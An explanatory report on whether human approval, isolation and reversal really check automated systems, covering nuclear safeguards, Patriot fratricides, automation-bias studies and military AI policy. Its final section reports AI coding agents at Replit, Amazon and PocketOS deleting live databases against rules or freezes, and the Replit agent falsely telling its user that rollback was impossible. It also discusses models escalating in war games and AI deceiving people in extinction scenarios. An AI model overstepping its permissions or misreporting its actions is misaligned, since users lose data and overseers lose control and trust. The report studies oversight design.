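Several safeguards on the first bomb failed because the same event triggered them all. Suppose a bomb has four safety devices and each fails in one accident in 100. All four fail in one accident in 100 million if the failures are independent, but in one in 100 if a crash always defeats three of them together. Over the following decades, engineers responded with devices that depend on different physical conditions. A standard from 1968 requires the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to be below one in a million.

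A simple switch was the safeguard that worked at Goldsboro. Like the fail-safe at Petro Rabigh, it needed no one's attention at the time. The two-person rule did not help, and the danger had passed before anyone could have intervened.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the warning, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although the computer had rated it as highly reliable.

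He judged correctly when both the satellite sensors and the software that interpreted their data had failed. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably registered as the flame of a missile.

Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence was weak, because missiles would not yet have been within range. He also admitted that he had not been certain. A less sceptical officer might have passed the same warning on as real.

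Petrov could not launch anything, and the officers above him would have had their own chance to doubt the warning, so the popular accounts that often credit him with personally preventing a nuclear war may overstate his role. The case is good evidence that a knowledgeable person can catch a machine's error, but not of how often this happens. If he had judged the warning to be real, the Soviet leadership would have had less time and more reason to fear an attack, which would have been dangerous even if it did not lead directly to a launch.

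Petrov was also allowed to reject the warning, because his job was to assess it. An operator instructed to forward every high-confidence alert is technically a human in the loop but isn't allowed to reject one.

### Six missiles at the wrong base

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 for transfer to Barksdale in Louisiana. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones.

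Staff were supposed to check the missiles at several points between the storage building and take-off, and each check could have caught the mistake. Investigators found that staff had skipped checks or done them carelessly, partly because the base had replaced its formal tracking procedure with an informal one. One officer on the aircraft inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the dummies. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale the next morning and stood there for another nine hours before a ground crew inspected the missiles properly and found the warheads. By then about 36 hours had passed, and nobody at Minot had noticed that six warheads were missing.

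Multi-person custody failed almost completely here. At each stage people could assume that somebody else had already done the check, so the approvals were far from independent. The protections inside the warheads did not fail, but the incident did not really test them, because the aircraft did not crash and nobody tried to use the weapons. The Air Force returned the missiles to proper custody without any harm, but a thief would have had the same 36 hours to get away before anyone started looking.

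Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general in June 2008, after this incident and a separate mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan. If a two-person system as well funded as the Air Force's could lapse into routine, a power company's approval rule probably can too. The likely cause was that the checks had found nothing wrong for years, and checks on an AI that nearly always behaves well should also find nothing wrong for long periods.

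### No recall after launch

Armed forces do not fit working missiles with a way to destroy them in flight, as they do test missiles, partly because an enemy might learn to send the destruct signal. A bomber crew, however, can turn back at any time before releasing its weapons. A state can therefore keep some ability to reverse a decision by relying on bombers, but this adds hours of delay.

Storing warheads separately from missiles has a similar effect. If a crew needs several hours to fit a warhead, leaders have several hours to find out that a warning was false. British banks likewise have extra time to hold a suspicious payment, but an enemy might destroy stored warheads during the delay. Countries that fear a surprise attack therefore keep some missiles ready to launch.

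Advance notice of test launches removes one source of false alarms. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Yeltsin's command briefcase was activated for what may have been the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the message had not reached the crews. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes an American proposal that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty notify each other of launches. The five had not agreed to it by May 2026, and China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine missile test that July.

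### What governments have promised about AI

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Its list does not include Israel or North Korea. The wording of the promises varies more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests:

| Commitment | What it requires | Where it applies |
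|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions" | Executing the president's decision |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" | Informing and executing the president's decision |

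The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is narrower than the 2022 one. It would allow an AI to detect an attack, judge its size and recommend a response, as long as a person then made the decision. The 2022 wording also covers the information leading up to a decision. However, it does not define "critical", and "involvement" could mean little more than watching a screen.

The American law states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, but it sets no test or penalty. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* describes a 2023 bill in Congress that aimed specifically to block an AI from launching nuclear weapons. The bill did not pass.

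Russia accepts human control as an important limit but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they have no clear legal definition. This position preserves Russia's freedom of action, but the objection has merit. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds no shared understanding of what "human in the loop" and similar terms mean.

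On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, so without the support of any nuclear-weapon state this one changes little in practice.

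The United States voted no, even though the resolution's central demand resembles its own policy. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five, according to a United Nations press release. The American delegation objected that the broader text could lead to a global body with central control over AI, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains. The United States seems to have objected more to international rules in general than to keeping humans in control.

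### The position in late 2026

The American pledge has survived a change of government. The Biden administration made it jointly with Britain and France in August 2022 and repeated it in its review of nuclear policy that October. The Trump administration does not plan a new review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. But in a May 2026 report, the administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases".

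International progress has been slower. The 2026 NPT conference ended without agreement (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times reports that they set no timetable (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service wrote the same day that it was unclear whether the United States and China had followed up their 2024 statement on human control.

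The extent to which nuclear forces already use AI is also uncertain. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI for nuclear forces is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence and office work. They cite cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as an example of continuing work. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces described AI as integral to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, and much of the command's work is not part of a launch decision.

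### AI that launches and AI that informs

The pledges most clearly rule out letting an AI launch nuclear weapons itself. An AI could also warn of an attack, sort intelligence for analysts, or advise commanders on how to respond. A person would still decide in these cases, but the AI would affect what that person knew.

The risk of using AI to sort information is easy to overlook. Suppose satellites produce 10,000 images in a day and an AI passes the 50 most suspicious to an analyst. The analyst may study all 50 carefully and still miss something important in the other 9,950, which nobody has seen. A rule that requires human approval does not help, because nobody is asked to approve which images the AI leaves out.

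The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director Daryl Kimball, argues that commanders under pressure may consider only the options an AI gives them and overlook better ones. Kimball also worries about automation bias, for which experiments and the record of the Patriot missile batteries provide more direct evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on an AI's assessment and have no time to question it.

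This problem predates modern AI, because leaders have long depended on machines for warning. Petrov's satellites had no AI in the modern sense. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing American systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. A better system might have recognised the reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm.

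Even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are very rare. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, a sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Then:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

An AI that cut false alarms tenfold would raise this to about 1%. Adding a second, fully independent sensor with the same error rates would raise it to about 50% when both sounded, because both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. The United States seeks this kind of confirmation by comparing data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which detect the missile later.

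The benefit depends on the two sensors making independent errors. If one AI model interpreted both feeds, a flaw in the model could affect both, and the second alarm would add little evidence that the first was correct. A commander might see two confirmations without knowing that they came from the same software. Using different software and staff for each feed would avoid this, at some extra cost.

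A separate concern is that an AI may advise human leaders to escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports on a game in which five language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, and the game had no human leaders who could reject their decisions. The results are still a reason to test any advisory model in exercises with real commanders, including some in which its advice is deliberately bad.

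### The case for automation

The strongest argument for automation is that an enemy might otherwise hope to escape retaliation by launching a surprise attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their communications. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in a 2019 War on the Rocks article that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving the president too little time to decide, and that the United States should consider an AI-based system that would carry out responses the president had chosen in advance.

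In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. Most published accounts say a small crew in a protected bunker still had to make the final decision. Perimeter's defenders say it made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who knew retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real.

Missile submarines provide much the same assurance with people in control. They are hard to find, so a country that has them can absorb an attack and decide afterwards how to respond. This argument is fairly persuasive for the United States but weaker for countries with few or no such submarines, and it would weaken further if AI made submarines easier to track. A 2018 RAND paper, which the World Economic Forum (2018) summarised, raised the concern that computers might upset nuclear deterrence and push people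 into disastrous decisions.

An automated system would also have to work the first time without realistic testing. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train it on simulations, and its worst errors would probably come from events the simulations left out. A false launch would be far worse than a delayed one for any country whose submarines would survive an attack.

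Speed can help if it gives people more time. If an AI cut the analysis of a warning from five minutes to one, the president could have four more minutes to think. Kimball instead expects faster systems to lead commanders to act faster. The outcome depends on the procedures, and a rule that reserved the saved minutes for human discussion would have almost no drawbacks.

Other uses are less controversial. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits for planning, for predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and for the safety and security of the weapons. An AI that compared storage records with what guards could see might have caught the mistake at Minot within an hour. It would not have needed a connection to the launch system.

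Kimball proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct independent reviews of how its systems could fail, including the role of AI. These reviews seem more achievable at present than a treaty because states could do them alone and in secret, but outsiders would be unable to judge how honest they were.

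### RAND's study of extinction

Lee wanted people to keep control of weapons so that a rogue AI could not use them. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers what would happen if an AI could use them. It examines three ways an AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

The study found nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are too numerous and widely spread for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to kill them all directly. He also thinks the fallout and the cooling from smoke would probably leave some survivors. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat.

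This result depends on physical limits and does not show whether launch safeguards would hold. It also uses a very demanding standard, since a war that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive and would not count as extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

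According to the study, an AI would need the aim of causing human extinction and access to critical physical systems to attempt it by any of the three routes. The Sociable adds the power to make decisions. The researchers also thought the AI would have to deceive or persuade people to avoid discovery, and be able to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

Most of these conditions are unnecessary for an ordinary nuclear war. An AI with no hostile aim and no access to weapons could contribute to one by giving a false warning to a leader who believed it. If the leader then gave a properly authorised order, the locks would not prevent a launch and the crews would carry it out. The most important safeguards against this are separate sensors, time to think, and officers who are free to say the computer is wrong.

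## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and human approval under time pressure

American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew. Both times the Patriot's computers misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers in charge accepted the classification. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, while a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons might have ten.

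A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where soldiers watch a screen. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other clues. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the system to fire, which is called being "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator "on the loop" stops it.

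### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no answer, and the crew fired.

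A person therefore did approve this launch. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, gives several reasons why that approval was such a weak check:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them.
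- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and saw little of the wider air traffic.
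- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the crew could not have known that, and a real missile might have killed them while they waited. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

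### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second check before any launch, but the arrangement failed on 2 April.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of how Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

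In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending to prepare but not yet to fire. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit the F/A-18 instead.

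The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether anyone ordered a launch. If Hawley is right, the person who carried out the extra approval step did not realise that it now triggered a launch. In both accounts, agreement between several stations made a false track more believable. The stations' errors were clearly not independent, so agreement among three of them gave much less assurance than the crews seem to have assumed.

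Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, unlike a nuclear missile. According to Hawley, an Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted.

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

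### Training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

The board criticised how the system treated everything else in the sky. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software, an approach that would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 4,000, it would have classified 99.975% of friendly flights correctly but still raised about ten false alarms, roughly as many as there were real missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would then have been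 wrong about half the time.

The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and a fix for the encrypted form of IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse it. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley had warned about relying on automation in a 1992 paper, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

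In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at supervising a machine that rarely needs them, and that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

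He doesn't conclude that people should approve every shot. Operators who insisted on checking each target could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. Crews need to learn when to trust the system, and in his view only hands-on practice with difficult cases teaches them that.

### Experiments on catching a machine's errors

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from a person or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

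This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer worse. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge instead of training them, and its participants were ordinary adults making decisions with no lives at stake.

Holbrook and colleagues measured how bad AI advice affects people's accuracy in a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*. In two experiments with a total of 558 people, participants saw images briefly and decided which showed enemies and which showed civilians. An AI then agreed or disagreed at random. Most people changed their answer when the AI disagreed, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They could not look at the images again, so they could check the AI's advice only against their fading memory.

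Professionals make these errors too. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire and pilots said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough reason to do so. Many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. In a 2001 follow-up, crews of two did no better than pilots working alone, and neither training about automation bias nor on-screen reminders to verify had any effect. This is fairly direct evidence against relying on a second approver who sees the same display.

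Experience helps, but only partly. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and published the results in *Radiology* in 2023:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

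In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave chatbot diagnoses to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received some flawed advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone.

Human review helps in some conditions. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two on its own. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, presumably because they could tell which advice to reject. Where the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse. A reviewer is therefore most useful for decisions where people have information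 the machine lacks, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due home.

### Lavender and approval in 20 seconds

Patriot crews had to decide quickly because a missile seemed to be coming at them. In target selection, the time pressure usually comes from the number of targets, which commanders can control.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said that early in the war the army accepted Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names showed that the system was about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the target was male.

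The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The denial and the report could both be partly accurate, because staff can treat a database's output as a list of targets even if that is not its official purpose. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, which outsiders have no records to check against and which does not establish that every approval was so quick.

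If the figures are right, the check was almost useless. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and confirming that a target was male would not have protected any of the men among them. At 20 seconds per name, one analyst could check the whole list in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, or a little over nine weeks for 50 analysts working 40 hours a week. The army could have done that longer review if it had accepted a slower campaign.

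### American use in 2026

American forces have used AI on a large scale to help choose targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury against Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers can review targets at the same time, so we can't tell from the rate how long anyone spent on each.

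Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was outdated. The strike illustrates how little an approver can add by checking a target against the same outdated data used to select it. It doesn't establish that an AI picked the school, and people working without AI could have made the same error.

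A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The statement did not cover what that person sees, how long they have to decide or how often they refuse.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding to switch on an automatic defence in a particular area for one night, and the weapon could then choose its own targets.

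An article in War on the Rocks by someone who worked on the directive's 2023 update calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop for the tactical use of force. The Pentagon may still follow a stricter practice than its policy requires, but a human can't literally be "always in the loop" when a Patriot is in automatic mode.

The Pentagon's own categories are clearer than the slogan. Just Security matches two of them to the usual terms:

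| Pentagon category | What the person does | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an attack | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | None that fits well |

A Pentagon directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, which roughly describes Patriot. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had been required to go through the review as of 2019.

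Some of the directive's design rules address what went wrong in 2003. A weapon's controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. A display that met this rule might have warned the officer in the F/A-18 case that a ready launcher would fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a weapon's design largely determines, before it is fielded, how well people can oversee it. Patriot's history mostly supports this, though better training and communications would also have helped.

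The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Most of it therefore seems not to apply to software that only recommends targets for people to strike with ordinary aircraft, even though quickly approving a bad recommendation can kill just as many people.

Critics have long objected to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) said the update missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the phrase as a flexible standard under which people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon. Flexibility is useful because a rule strict enough for a planned air strike could leave a ship defenceless against a missile, but it also makes the standard hard to fail.

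The wording may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that a human on the loop could satisfy.

A Senate committee approved a more detailed version in June. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require weapons to have a way for operators to stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. It would also forbid planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS reports that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

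### When approval adds a real check

A reviewer needs enough time to look at something besides the machine's recommendation. The time needed depends on the decision, but an organisation can work it out by timing careful reviews, then limit requests to the number its staff can handle. If requests arrive faster than that, people will either fall behind or stop checking.

The reviewer also needs information that the machine did not supply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have held fire if they had been able to check quickly with headquarters whether a friendly aircraft was on that route. In the F/A-18 case, more confirmation made matters worse because it came from sensors and displays that shared the same fault.

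Reviewers need to practise with a machine that is sometimes wrong. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had met rare failures of the adviser during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some risk remained. Airport X-ray machines provide similar practice at work by inserting images of fictional weapons into real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A bank or an army could likewise add false recommendations to a reviewer's queue and block anyone from acting on them. If a reviewer caught only three out of 20, managers would know that the approval step was adding little, whether it covered air strikes or an AI agent's requests.

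Reviewers must also be able to refuse a request without being penalized for it. If a manager counts approvals per hour, a careful reviewer looks slow, and one who stops a valid request may have to explain the delay. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. So it probably helps to judge reviewers on whether their approvals and refusals were sound, as long as honest mistakes don't end careers.

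The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them, so no policy could have made refusing to fire seem safe to them. When people have only a minute to decide, others have to make most of the useful judgments beforehand. Planners could have kept returning aircraft away from the batteries, and engineers could have narrowed the computer's criteria to missiles Iraq was likely to have.

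## AI agents with access to live systems, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, AI agents, which use software tools to take actions, have deleted company data, interrupted a cloud service and broken into other organisations' computers. No outside attacker directed the agents in the cases below. Most of the harm was small compared with a regional power cut, but the cases are the most direct tests so far of whether approval, isolation and reversal limit a misbehaving AI.

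### Replit, July 2025

An AI agent from Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database despite a freeze he had declared on all changes. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the service. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). He had told the agent to change no code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

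Lemkin had asked for an approval step, but these rules seem to have existed only as text that the agent read, so the agent could act without human approval.

It is unclear how quickly Lemkin noticed the deletion. When he did, the agent wrongly told him he could not use Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier state. He believed this at first, then tried the feature and got his data back. LatestLY reproduces his post that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, so he could have checked the agent's answer in a few minutes. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged it.

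The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model can give a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not it is true. A log of the agent's commands would be more reliable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and announced better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. The separation is probably the most useful change, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

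### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud customers in one mainland China region could not use AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending, for about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Reuters' summary of the newspaper's report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the newspaper's four unnamed sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

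Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the interruption as brief and extremely limited, and says no customer contacted it about the problem. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second AI-related incident affected its cloud.

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Somebody gave the agent more access than it should have had. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent then chose to delete a whole environment to fix one fault. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, although an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated. Amazon's explanation also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for least privilege, since an agent without permission to delete the environment could not have done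 so.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that nobody else had to approve the change. Peer review should help more if the reviewer sees what the agent is about to do than if the reviewer approves access once and the agent then works alone for hours. Amazon has not said how soon staff noticed the fault or how they restored the service, and there are no reports of lost data.

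### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and that volume held the live database.

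Crane's project rules and Cursor's instructions both prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unless the user asked. As with Replit, these safeguards were only text. The agent had found a credential that allowed far more than its task required, and Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Crane says he did not know how much access the credential gave. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes that the company offered narrower credentials but did not make it obvious which kind to choose.

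Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but more than 60 times as long as the deletion took.

The most recent backups were on the same volume as the database, so they seemed to be lost too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, but his customers had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

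More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, but does not say whether it used one here.

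PocketOS may also have benefited from the publicity. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a database through the same kind of deletion and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The two cases may have differed technically, but a company can't rely on a recovery that its provider's own staff believe is impossible.

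Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions that people made through its website. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been enough. It would not help a company that noticed the deletion only after a long weekend. Railway still warns in its guide that wiping a volume deletes the backups on it, and recommends exporting the data separately. A company that exported its database every night to a place its agents could not reach would risk losing a day of bookings instead of three months.

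### How often people approve agents' requests

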